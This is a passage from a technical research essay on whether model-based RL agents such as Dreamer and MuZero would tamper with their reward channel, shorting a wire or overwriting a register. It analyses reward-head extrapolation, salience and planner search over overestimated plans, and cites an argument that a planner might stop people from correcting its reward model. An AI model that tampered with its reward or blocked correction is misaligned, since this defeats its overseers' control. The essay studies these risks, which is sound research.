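*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the experiment closest in structure to the button example. Agents learned to reach an object in a small maze, such as a red cross. Because the maze held no other object, colour and shape predicted reward equally well. Brown and Young trained 108 agents, some on one object and some on two in sequence, and then tested each in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs. Shape usually influenced the agents'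 choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and the colour black the weakest.

The agents' choices were also orderly. Brown and Young fitted a single score to each object for each agent. In about 90 percent of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training had never shown the agents two rewarded objects together, so it had not required a consistent ranking. This is evidence that behaviour outside the training data need not be erratic.

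They also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. If $\phi$ lists the features of the training object and $\phi'$ those of a new one, the value of the new object is proportional to

$$\frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{T}\phi}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^2}$$

where the matrix $S$ describes how salient each feature is and how features affect one another. If $S$ contains only the sizes $a_i$ on its diagonal, this formula gives exactly the shares of the linear head. The full model predicted the preferences of 298 agents better than the alternatives they tried, including one without interactions between features. They used one kind of network, trained each agent with a single random seed, and measured behaviour instead of reward predictions. Salience might work quite differently in a world model's latent state.

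Research on language models suggests that the features a network has before reward training can affect the rewards it later predicts. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines the scores that reward models give to each token in their vocabulary as a reply to a prompt. The scores differed systematically between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of language models. The researchers traced the differences to the probabilities the base models assigned before any reward training. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. A reward head on a large pretrained world model might also inherit preferences that are absent from its reward data.

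More varied training can separate a proxy from the intended goal, but whether it does depends on the training method. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for high average reward with training that limits the agent's worst shortfall. If only one level in 1,000 distinguishes the two goals, an agent that follows the proxy loses at most 0.1 percent of the achievable average reward, and imperfect training can easily fail to correct so small a loss. In the paper's grid worlds, training on randomly varied levels produced goal misgeneralisation, and training to limit the worst shortfall was more robust. However, this second approach needs the correct reward on the levels that distinguish the goals. In the button-and-wire case, the reward for shorting the wire is 1, so an agent trained this way on levels with exposed wires would learn to short them.

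### Does it matter what the agent learns first?

The commenter also asked Byrnes whether the result depends on the order in which the agent learns things. Brown and Young found that it can. Features that earned reward in the first stage of training kept their influence after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, agents gave much less weight to the second object's new feature than they otherwise would have.

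The linear head behaves the same way. If its starting weights are $w^0$ and all successful episodes have the feature vector $\phi$, training to convergence gives

$$w = w^0 + \frac{1 - \phi \cdot w^0}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi$$

Suppose the world model at first encodes only the task and the button, and training gives each a share of 1/2. The world model later begins to encode the wire and the register. The head already predicts 1 for every success, so the numerator is 0 and the weights do not change. The shorted wire gets a score of 0, although the latent state now represents it perfectly. If the world model had encoded the wire and the register first, the score would be 1.

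This protection is fragile. Weight decay would slowly spread the credit over all four features, and if the features are equal in size, the score would drift back to 0.5. Brown and Young found that a version of their model that ignored the order of training stages did nearly as well as the full one, so order explained only a small part of the variation in preferences. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes wants the AI to understand the world well before its first reward, so order offers no protection there and his argument depends on salience.

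### Means mistaken for ends

A value function is supposed to give credit to events that lead to reward, but a reward predictor that does so is making a mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how serious this mistake can be in reward functions learned from human choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. In the second case, a system that treats eating vegetables as the goal has mistaken a means for an end.

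Their example has three states. The agent usually has to wait a long time in a common state, where its reward is 0. It then passes through an intermediate state, where its reward is −1, and reaches a goal, where its reward is large. After that it returns to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the intermediate state.

Suppose the goal gives a reward of 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose a learned reward function is correct except that it gives the intermediate state +1, because people value what comes after it. Under this function, the cycle earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst possible average.

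Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value leads to this worst outcome if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. They also show how standard methods produce the confusion. Suppose people compare pairs of single transitions and take into account the future rewards they expect from each, while the learning method assumes they consider only the immediate reward. Even with unlimited data, the learned reward function then equals the value function plus a constant.

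Dreamer's reward head is trained to predict recorded rewards, so this confusion does not arise when those rewards are correct. It can arise when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, as in the proposal by Leike and colleagues. For example, people might prefer clips in which a robot opens a wall panel, because an open panel lets it repair a fault. The reward model could then give a high score to open panels in general. An agent that opened a panel to reach the wire would receive that reward even though nobody had approved of tampering.

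### Entangled features and untrained combinations

The linear calculation assumes four separate features. A network usually stores a feature as a direction in its latent state, and directions can overlap, so a change in one feature partly looks like a change in another. Brown and Young observed this effect in their mazes, where training on one feature sometimes raised or lowered the value of another. They call this feature confusion.

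To see the effect on the score, let O and B have size 3 and W and M size 1, and let the directions for the button and the wire overlap by $c$, the cosine of the angle between them. The smallest weights that fit the data then give the shorted wire a score of

$$\hat{r} = \frac{2 + 3c}{20 + 6c}$$

Without overlap this is 0.1, as before. With $c = 0.5$ it rises to 0.15, because a live wire partly resembles a pressed button. With $c = -0.5$ it falls to 0.03, low enough for the planner to prefer one finished task in 16 steps. A designer could not tell these cases apart by knowing only how prominent each feature was.

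With nonlinear heads, tampering can also activate hidden units that output 0 throughout training. For example, a unit that computes $\max(0, W - B)$ outputs 0 after both success and failure, since the wire and the button always match in training, but outputs 1 when the agent shorts the wire. The unit does not affect the training loss, so training never adjusts the weight $u$ that connects it to the output. The score for shorting the wire therefore includes the initial value of $u$. A hundred such units with independent initial weights of standard deviation 0.1 would add a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.

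Such a score would vary arbitrarily between seeds, and one could not predict it from the features that the head learned to use. Starting the final layer at zero, as Dreamer does, would set $u$ to 0 and remove this source of variation for any unit that stays completely inactive in training. But units that respond even slightly in training acquire weights, and they may respond much more strongly to the shorted wire.

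### What a better world model changes

In terms of the linear head, the commenter predicts that W and M will grow relative to O and B as agents become more capable. If W and M reached three times the size of O and B, the shorted wire would score 0.9 instead of 0.1. Byrnes's example of the agent with the drawer of buttons is a reply to this prediction, since the agent understands circuits in detail and still cares about the button.

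The drawer also supports Byrnes's argument in a way he does not mention. An agent that builds circuits has seen many live wires that brought no reward, so "a wire is live" predicts reward poorly. Only a feature specific to the wire behind the wall fits the data, and a world model might represent that wire less prominently than wires in general. Likewise, only a feature specific to the reward button fits the data, but the agent sees that button in every successful episode.

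Varied training favours the commenter. Suppose the agent works in ten rooms, each with its own button, and its reward always passes through the same register. To keep the calculation short, let the latent state contain only a feature for each button and one for the register, all of equal size. In every room, the register's share $m$ and that room's button share must add up to 1. The smallest weights minimise

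$$m^2 + 10\,(1-m)^2$$

which gives $m = 10/11$, or about 0.91. With one room it would be 0.5. The register gains credit because it is present in every success, while each button is present in only a tenth of them. Even if every button feature is three times as large as the register's, the register's share rises from 0.1 with one room to 0.53 with ten. Overwriting the register would get that score with no button pressed.

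Byrnes could answer that a good world model also has a general feature for "a person pressed the reward button". If that feature is as large as the register's and all features are again of equal size, the two get about 0.48 each. Better representations can therefore strengthen either side. None of the experiments above measured how the relative prominence of a task and its reward channel changes as a world model improves.

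### Low, middling and high scores

Faults in the reward channel can matter more than salience. A single forgotten press after a success contradicts the task rule, so a head that fits all its data must give O no credit. If the features are equal, B, W and M then get shares of 1/3 each, and the shorted wire scores 0.67. If a loose connection stops the current after a press, the button rule fails too. The shares of O and B must then add up to 0, and those of W and M to 1, regardless of feature size.

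The table gives the linear head's score for the shorted wire in each situation, assuming separate features and no weight decay.

| Situation in training | All features equal | Task and button three times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Latent state omits the wire and the register | 0 | 0 |
| Head learned from task and button before the others appeared | 0 | 0 |
| All four features from the start, channel never fails | 0.5 | 0.1 |
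| The same, with a forgotten press | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| The same, with a press that the wire fails to carry | 1 | 1 |

Byrnes's prediction of a low score therefore holds only if the button is prominent and the agent almost never sees the channel fail. The commenter's prediction of a high score holds only if the latent state encodes the wire or the register and some experience separates them from the button. A single fault among thousands of episodes changes the average loss very little, so if training stops early, the head may give nearly the same score as before the fault.

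## Smoothness and how networks behave far from their data

The arguments from simplicity and from salience are both about which rule a reward head has learned. Another argument works without knowing the rule. A network's output normally changes little when its input changes little, so a shorted wire that looks much like an ordinary failure should get a similar score, close to 0.

This is reasonable for states near the training data. Farther away, smoothness alone permits almost any score, and researchers have found networks that behave very differently there.

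### How much smoothness rules out

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, give the standard definition of smoothness in this sense. A function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,\lVert x - y\rVert$$

The constant $L$ is a limit on how steep the function can be. If a reward head fits every training reward $r_i$ exactly, then each training state limits the score of a new state $s^*$. With $d_i$ for the distance between $s^*$ and training state $i$, the limits are

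$$\max_i\,(r_i - L d_i) \;\le\; \hat{r}(s^*) \;\le\; \min_i\,(r_i + L d_i)$$

Suppose the nearest training state is a failure with reward 0, the others are too far away to matter, and $L = 2$.

| Distance from the failure | Possible scores |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| 1 | −2 to 2 |
| 10 | −20 to 20 |

The bound excludes a score above 0.064, the earlier threshold for preferring the wire to one finished task, only within a distance of 0.032.

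A smaller $L$ would tighten the limits, but the training rewards set a minimum for it. With four features of size 1, success is the point (1, 1, 1, 1) and failure is (0, 0, 0, 0). These points are 2 apart and their rewards differ by 1, so $L$ must be at least 0.5. The shorted wire, at (0, 0, 1, 1), is about 1.41 from both, so even the smoothest head can give it any score from 0.29 to 0.71. None of these scores is low enough to make the planner avoid tampering. If the task and button features are three times as large, the shorted wire is much closer to failure than to success, and the smoothest head's range falls to 0.05 to 0.32.

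Networks can produce every score in such a range. *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* (Hong and Kratsios, 2024) studies networks of ReLU units, the standard kind that output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The paper considers finitely many points whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1 and have finitely many binary digits. If the values assigned to any two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them, the paper proves that some ReLU network passes through all of the values with the same constant $L$, for a suitable measure of distance. The shorted wire can be one of these points, with any score the bound allows.

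The smoothness of a trained network is also hard to measure. Computing the constant exactly is intractable for large networks, so Khromov and Singh calculate upper and lower bounds. The upper bound is the product of the most that each layer can stretch its input, and the lower bound is the steepest slope at any training example. For ResNet-50, the image classifier from the random-seed experiments, the two differ by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the steepest slope among a million sampled points was 144, close to the lower bound of 136, and Khromov and Singh conclude that the lower bound is more realistic around the data. But smoothness was already informative in that region. A tampered state may lie outside it, where only the upper bound is guaranteed to hold, and that bound is too large to be useful.

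Even a very smooth function can depart abruptly from its past behaviour. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with the sine function and a ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it. The two never differ by more than about 0.007 between −π and π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. The paper also shows that how a network extrapolates depends on its input features. A network that receives the sine and cosine of $x$ instead of $x$ itself gets no unfamiliar inputs beyond π, because the same pairs of values repeat.

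Stronger assumptions do give guarantees. *Into the danger zone* (2026) establishes stable extrapolation for holomorphic functions, which equal a convergent power series around every point, so their values in one region determine their values elsewhere. The result requires the true function to be holomorphic, and there is little reason to assume this of a reward that jumps from 0 to 1 when two wires touch.

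### A predictor with a built-in default

Some methods have a definite answer for unfamiliar states. A Gaussian process predicts the reward of a state from its similarity to the training states. It starts from a default value $m$, the prior mean, and corrects it:

$$\hat{r}(s^*) = m + k(s^*)^{T} K^{-1} (r - m)$$

Here $k(s^*)$ lists the similarity of the new state to each training state, $K$ contains the similarities among the training states, and $r$ lists their rewards. A common measure of similarity is $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two states and $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the new state is far from all the training states, every entry of $k(s^*)$ is close to 0, so the correction is also close to 0 and the prediction is close to $m$.

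With $m = 0$, $\ell = 1$ and a single training state that earned 1, the prediction is 0.995 at a distance of 0.1 from that state, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. For the shorted wire in the example with four equal features, the prediction is 0.32 when $\ell = 1$ and 0.02 when $\ell = 0.5$. If the designer sets $m = -1$ and $\ell = 0.5$, the score for the same wire and data is about −0.95. The score for a sufficiently unfamiliar state is therefore close to whatever value of $m$ the designer chose.

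*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) builds on the known result that the predictions of an infinitely wide network trained to convergence, averaged over random starting weights, follow the formula above with $m = 0$. The similarity of two inputs is then the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other. Far from the data, such networks stop resembling the method above, because this similarity need not fade with distance. In a network without normalisation it can grow, and then the correction grows too.

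### Straight lines that never level off

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out what happens in ReLU networks. Start at the origin and move in a fixed direction $v$, so that the input is $tv$ for larger and larger $t$. Their theorem states that the output becomes a straight line:

$$f(tv + hv) - f(tv) \;\to\; \beta_v\, h \qquad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

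The slope $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and the training data, and the deviation from it shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proof covers two-layer networks trained with squared error, in the limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. Xu and colleagues then tested ordinary networks with various depths, widths and learning rates. Outside the range of the data, straight lines explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the outputs along these directions, and the outputs often became nearly linear close to the edge of the data.

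If the slope is positive, the score can rise without limit. The linear head in the button example gave a score of 2.75 when the agent wrote 10 to the register, and it would give about 250 for 1,000. By the theorem, the score from a nonlinear ReLU head also eventually follows a straight line, though its slope may be positive, negative or zero.

Extrapolating in a straight line is sometimes correct. "Reward equals the register" is a linear rule, and Xu and colleagues prove that a network learns a linear function correctly everywhere if its training inputs extend in all directions from the origin. Their networks made much larger errors when one input dimension had stayed constant in training or had taken only one sign. They connect this to missing combinations of features, such as photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. The button example is an extreme case, because all four variables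 change together in training and the states therefore vary along a single direction.

Many newer networks replace ReLU with smooth units such as GELU. A GELU unit is nearly linear for large positive inputs and nearly 0 for large negative ones. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, found that a GELU network usually rises on both sides of its data, even though each unit levels off on one side. They trained a network with 64 hidden units to compute $x^2$ between −3 and 3. The 34 units with positive input weights dominated the output far to the right of the data, and the other 30 dominated it far to the left. At 200 and −200 the network returned about 1,100 and 1,180, far below the true value of 40,000 but far above 9, the largest value in training.

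Of 15 such networks of different widths, 14 diverged on both sides. In the exception, every input weight was positive, so the output on the left returned to a constant. A network of sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, reached plateaus near 20 and 23. Rocha and colleagues measured functions of one variable, so their experiment shows how networks with a given activation function can behave, but not how often a reward head with hundreds of inputs behaves this way.

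Related evidence comes from *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), in which researchers fitted value functions to recorded data from simulated robots, then searched for the action that each function scored highest. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible action, the recorded actions in four datasets had an average size of 0.62 to 0.84, while the highest-scoring actions averaged 0.95 to 0.99. The learned functions had extended the upward trend at the edge of the data, so the search found actions close to the robots' limits.

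### Normalisation bounds the score without lowering it

Many networks contain layer normalisation, which takes the numbers in a layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the numbers by ten therefore doesn't change what the next layer receives. Ziomek and colleagues prove that one such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network keeps the network's average output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. They also construct training data that make the output of the same networks grow without limit when there is no normalisation.

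Their experiments with small networks are consistent with this. When they fitted a sine wave, a line and a parabola, the predictions of networks without normalisation continued the local trend past the edge of the data, while those of networks with it quickly levelled off. They also trained networks on real data to predict a structural property of small proteins, then tested them on larger ones. Networks with normalisation explained 50 percent of the variance for the larger proteins, and the network without it explained 31 percent. Both kinds did about equally well on proteins like those in training.

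A bounded score can still be far too high. The bound in the proof grows in proportion to the number of training examples, so it rules out very little for an agent with a million recorded steps. Adding layer normalisation to the robots' value functions also barely changed where their highest-scoring actions lay, and the average size of those actions was still between 0.94 and 0.99.

### Drift towards the average reward

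Experiments with high-dimensional inputs such as photographs point to a different pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs tend to approach one constant value as inputs become less familiar. The value is often close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output $c$ that gives the lowest training loss when the network has to ignore its input:

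$$c^* = \arg\min_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(c, r_i)$$

For squared error, $c^*$ is the mean training reward. For a classifier, it is the set of class frequencies in the training data.

Kang and colleagues used eight datasets, seven of images, including everyday objects, faces and skin lesions, and one of Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs were blurred or noisy photographs, sketches of objects the network knew from photographs, skin images from another country, and reviews by new customers. The researchers measured unfamiliarity by training a simple classifier to tell these inputs from the training data. The more easily the classifier told them apart, the closer the network's outputs came to the constant. This held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

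One of the losses made the network predict a variance along with a mean. On unfamiliar inputs, the predicted variance rose towards the overall variance of the training data. It would have fallen if the outputs were just fading to zero, so the network was approaching the constant with the lowest training loss.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers. Each layer multiplies its input features by a matrix of weights and adds a set of constants, called biases. The weights respond to a few directions, and the features of familiar inputs lie mostly in those directions. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that lie partly outside them, so the signal weakens further with each layer. By the last layers, the biases contribute most of the output. When the researchers replaced the features in a late layer with zeros, the remaining biases produced nearly the optimal constant solution.

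Their theory explains the shrinking signal better than it explains the constant. They analyse networks that sort inputs into two classes, and find that the final bias depends on the hardest training examples, those nearest the boundary between the classes. The bias matches the overall average only if these examples contain the same mix of classes as the rest. In an agent's record with 2 percent successes, half of the hard cases might be successes, and the default would then lie midway between success and failure. The theory does not cover a reward head trained with squared error, where the evidence is experimental.

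In one of the experiments, Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict reward. For each photograph, the agent could name one of ten classes or abstain. A correct answer earned +1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. If a network ignores the photograph, its best predictions are $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ for each class and 0 for abstaining. As they added noise to pictures of cars, the predictions moved towards these values and the agent abstained more often. They had chosen the penalties so that the default would be cautious. An ordinary classifier, trained only to name the right class, almost never abstained.

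The drift has exceptions. When the researchers altered images of digits to mislead the network, the features grew instead of shrinking, and the outputs moved away from the constant. The same happened when they added speckled noise to photographs of faces in a test of a network that estimated age, although blurring the photographs produced the usual drift. The network estimated higher ages for the speckled faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A novel state can evidently contain an exaggerated version of something the network already uses, and a live wire with an unusually strong current could have the same effect on a reward head.

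### Later tests of the drift

Later results support parts of this account. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller features than familiar ones, for example when a classifier of animals and vehicles receives photographs of house numbers. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses transformers that make predictions from tables of data and derives that they give the same prediction for all very unfamiliar inputs. The derivation relies on an assumption that the paper defends only for networks with one attention layer.

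*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes a trained network's output in terms of the corrections the network received in training. An input gets weak or ambiguous corrections if it depends on feature directions that the training data did not use. Weak corrections leave the output near its starting value, which is 0 for a reward head like Dreamer's. But every training example also adjusts the biases, which affect unfamiliar inputs too. Whether the output on unfamiliar inputs defaults to the starting value or the mean reward therefore depends on how much of the learning went into the biases.

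Pretraining changes the default more. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter language model to predict 1 for correct answers to quiz questions and 0 for wrong ones. In the training data, half the answers on topics the language model knew were correct. The answers on unfamiliar topics were all correct in one version of the data and all wrong in the other. On new questions about unfamiliar topics, the predictions approached 1 in the first version and 0 in the second, which is the average label of the unfamiliar training examples rather than of the whole training set.

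An agent with a large pretrained world model might behave the same way. Suppose it earned a reward on 2 percent of all its steps, but on 10 percent of the few steps that were strange according to its world model, perhaps because its trainers rewarded it for trying new things. Its default reward prediction for another strange state could then be 0.1 instead of 0.02.

### Larger inputs and unused directions

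Rising lines and drift towards the mean are compatible, because they come from different kinds of unfamiliar input. Suppose the last layer of a reward head reads two features and computes

$$\hat{r} = 1 \cdot \phi_1 + 0 \cdot \phi_2 + 0.02$$

In training, successes have the features (0.98, 0) and failures (−0.02, 0), so the scores are exactly 1 and 0. If 2 percent of steps are successes, the mean reward is 0.02, which equals the bias.

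| Features of the new state | How it differs from a success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (9.8, 0) | Ten times as large in the same direction | 9.82 |
| (0, 9.8) | Equally large, but in an unused direction | 0.02 |
| (3, 9.8) | Partly each | 3.02 |

The first two states are equally far from the origin, so a detector based on the size of the features would treat them alike. The theorem about straight lines describes the first state, and the experiments with photographs mostly describe the second. The second state's score also depends on the second feature having a weight of 0. Training would not remove a nonzero starting weight on that feature, as with the hidden units that stay inactive in training, and a weight of 0.1 would raise the score from 0.02 to 1.

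Rocha and colleagues similarly reconcile the findings by expecting outputs to diverge in networks with no normalisation and no output limit, and to drift to a constant where normalisation, a limited output or a high-dimensional input prevents divergence. Ziomek and colleagues add that two high-dimensional inputs are usually almost perpendicular, so data that cause explosive growth are unlikely. Normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, since Kang and Setlur's team saw the features shrink in networks with and without it.

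The case in the first row of the table is difficult to reach in Dreamer and MuZero. MuZero rescales each hidden state so that its entries lie between 0 and 1. The code in Dreamer's latent state is a set of choices from fixed lists, so it cannot take unusually large values. Dreamer also compresses numerical sensor readings on a logarithmic scale, so a reading of 1,000 enters the encoder as about 6.9. In these agents, a tampered state is more likely to be a new combination of ordinary features than a familiar state with much larger values.

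A new combination need not lead to the mean reward either. With four equal features, the shorted wire consists of two parts:

$$(0,0,1,1) = \tfrac12\,(1,1,1,1) + \tfrac12\,(-1,-1,1,1)$$

The first part lies in the direction that separated success from failure in training, and the second lies in a direction that training never used. A linear head that starts from zero weights gives no weight to the second part and gives the first part half the score of a success, so the shorted wire scores 0.5, as in the earlier calculation, even if the mean reward is 0.02. The score would fall to the mean only if the wire lost nearly all the features that the head associates with reward.

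### Heads that choose among fixed values

The output layer can also limit the score. Dreamer's reward head, and MuZero's in Atari games, output a weighted average of fixed values, or bins, so the score can't be lower than the lowest bin or higher than the highest, whatever the latent state.

These limits are very wide. Hafner and colleagues place Dreamer's bins between −20 and 20 on a logarithmic scale, and the highest corresponds to $e^{20} - 1$, or about 485 million. MuZero's 601 bins run from −300 to 300 on a scale that compresses rewards roughly to their square roots, and undoing the compression gives a limit of about 58,700. For an agent whose rewards are 0 and 1, neither limit rules out any score a designer would worry about.

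A small probability on the wrong bin can change the score a lot. If a Dreamer head places all its other probability on 0, a probability of about 1 in 8 billion on the top bin raises the score above 0.064. MuZero averages on the compressed scale and undoes the compression afterwards, so the same score requires a probability of about 1 in 9,500. The classification loss is almost the same whether the probability on a wrong bin is one in a billion or one in a trillion, so training gives little direct protection against these errors.

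Dreamer's zero starting weights can limit the score on unfamiliar inputs, because they give all bins equal probability at first. Suppose the final layer's biases also start at zero, and training contains only the rewards 0 and 1. The bins that no reward has used then receive identical corrections at every training step, so their probabilities stay equal to one another for every input, including unfamiliar ones. Bins come in positive and negative pairs, and the contributions of a pair cancel when both of its bins are unused, as with the pair at plus and minus 485 million. In exact arithmetic, the score therefore cannot exceed the value of the bin just above 1, which is about 1.72 if the bins are one unit apart on the logarithmic scale.

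This argument does not cover a head whose final layer starts with random weights, or one that has occasionally been trained on very large rewards. It also still allows tampering to score high, since 1.72 is far above 0.064. Far along a ray, where the network's internal outputs change linearly, one bin usually gets nearly all the probability. The score then settles at that bin's value, which may be 0 or the value of the highest bin in use.

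If a binned head drifts to the optimal constant solution, its probabilities match how often each reward occurred in training. If the reward was 1 on 2 percent of steps and 0 on the rest, Dreamer's score becomes 0.02. MuZero's becomes about 0.017 because it averages on a compressed scale, which reduces the influence of the larger reward.

### Whether an average score is high or low

If the tampered state is so unfamiliar that the head predicts the mean reward, the planner's decision depends on its other options.

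Suppose an agent received a reward of 1 on 2 percent of its recorded steps, many of them from early in training, and now averages 0.05 per step. Over Dreamer's 16 imagined steps, shorting the wire would appear to earn about 0.31 and doing the task about 0.78, so the agent leaves the wire alone.

The value function may also drift towards the mean of its own targets. With an average reward of 0.02 per step and a discount of 0.997, that mean is about $0.02/0.003 = 6.7$, so the tampered future would score the same as an average state from the agent's past. Honest work at 0.05 per step is worth about 16.7. But if the agent gets stuck in a corner with no task in reach, the value of staying there may fall below 6.7, and tampering then scores higher.

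Now suppose that each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, a common way to encourage speed, and that one step in ten gives 0. The mean reward is −0.9. Over 16 steps, the predicted return is about −14.1 for the unfamiliar future and about −15.6 for carrying on at the ordinary rate, so the agent prefers the wire. It would still prefer honest work that ended the episode within 14 steps. In both examples the head predicts an average reward for the tampered state, and the agent chooses differently because its alternatives are different.

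The second case would still be dangerous without the minus sign. If the designers add 1 to every reward, the mean becomes 0.1 and an ordinary step earns 0, but the difference between them stays the same. The sign does matter if the head's output stays near a starting value of 0 instead of moving to the mean. For plans of equal length, the two defaults compare as follows.

| Rewards | Honest plan, per step | Default at the mean | Default at 0 |
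|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on 2 percent of steps | 0.05 | 0.02, leaves the wire | 0, leaves the wire |
| The same, minus 1 on every step | −0.95 | −0.98, leaves the wire | 0, shorts the wire |
| Cost of 1 on nine steps in ten | −1 | −0.9, shorts the wire | 0, shorts the wire |
| The same, plus 1 on every step | 0 | 0.1, shorts the wire | 0, indifferent |

Researchers have used the effect in the last column on purpose. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that adding a positive constant to every reward is equivalent to starting the value network at a lower level. The agent then rates untried actions below familiar ones and avoids them. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes how shifting rewards downward makes untried actions look better and so encourages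 exploration. If an agent can reach its own reward wire but has never tampered with it, tampering is one of these untried actions.

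## Why planners seek out overestimates, and what designers can do

A planner compares many imagined futures and acts on the one that scores highest. If the reward head overestimates the reward for a few of the many ways to tamper, the agent can choose one of them, even when tampering scores low on average.

### The highest of 10,000 scores

Suppose an agent has 10,000 ways to tamper with its reward channel, which differ in where it shorts the wire, which tools it uses, or what number it writes to the register. A plan's score is the total reward the head predicts for it. The tampering plans score 0.02 on average, and the head's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best plan without tampering finishes the task once and scores 1.

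Any one tampering plan has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of scoring above 1. Among 10,000 plans, about five do, and the planner needs only one. The expected highest score is

$$\mu + \sigma a_n = 0.02 + 0.3 \times 3.85 \approx 1.18$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the errors, and $a_n$ the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since $a_n$ grows slowly, the planner's choice depends on the order of magnitude of $n$.

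| Tampering plans compared | Expected highest score | Chance that it exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.77 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 1.18 | 99.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.48 | almost 100% |

Real errors are correlated. Two plans that short the same wire with different tools lead to nearly the same latent state, so the head makes nearly the same error on both. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the expected maximum becomes $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,a_n$. For 10,000 plans, the expected maximum falls to 0.84 when $\rho = 0.5$ and to 0.39 when $\rho = 0.9$.

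These are averages over many trained heads. Correlation makes the heads differ more from one another, because the shared part of a head's error moves all its tampering scores up or down together. With $\rho = 0.9$, roughly 2 percent of heads would still score some tampering plan above 1, and such a head would typically score even the average tampering plan above 0.6.

The effect also shrinks if the agent can reach few forms of tampering or searches weakly. A robot that cannot open the wall might have only ten options, as in the first row of the table. A planner that examines a random 100 of the 10,000 plans matches the second row. MuZero runs only 50 simulations per move in Atari, and its policy prior directs most of them to familiar actions. Dreamer's actor searches more thoroughly, because it keeps adjusting to new imagined trajectories throughout training.

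The head also makes errors on honest plans, and the planner favours the ones it overestimates. If 10,000 honest plans would each earn 1, and the head's independent errors on them had a standard deviation of 0.05, the best would score about 1.19, slightly more than the best tampering plan. The danger arises because the head makes larger errors on tampering plans, having been trained only on honest work.

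### Does further learning repair the errors?

The alignment researcher Erik Jenner makes a similar argument about agents that plan against a reward model trained on human feedback. Jenner deliberately makes the optimistic assumptions that the feedback is perfect but too expensive to use at every step, and that the agent's only goal is a high score from the learned model. Even so, the model covers a vast space of possible inputs and has training data for only a small part of it. Outside that part, it probably gives some input a higher score than any good outcome. Similarly, when researchers search for the image that an early image classifier rates as most dog-like, they get a strange pattern rather than a dog.

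Developers can correct errors in the reward model by training it alongside the agent. Whenever the agent exploits an error, people see the result and give it a low rating, which corrects the model. Jenner accepts that this works for exploits the agent discovers by trial and error. However, a planner can devise a plan entirely inside its world model, and the first execution may do irreversible harm. The agent might also predict that people will correct the reward model afterwards. If the current model gives that future a low score, the highest-scoring plan includes stopping them.

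Jenner's best guess is that the problem is serious, but he allows that a reward model accurate enough to be useful at all might also be robust enough to avoid it. He also allows that the model's highest-scoring outcomes might be close to outcomes people like.

Continued learning has a different effect on a reward head that forecasts a signal. Many of the 10,000 tampering plans would fail in practice. The agent might cut the wrong wire and receive 0, and training on that result would lower the score for similar plans. The planner would then try the next overestimated plan. If one of them works, the register holds 1 and training confirms the high score. Overestimates therefore lead the agent to explore tampering plans until it finds one that works or runs out of plans that score above honest work.

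### Planners that leave their data

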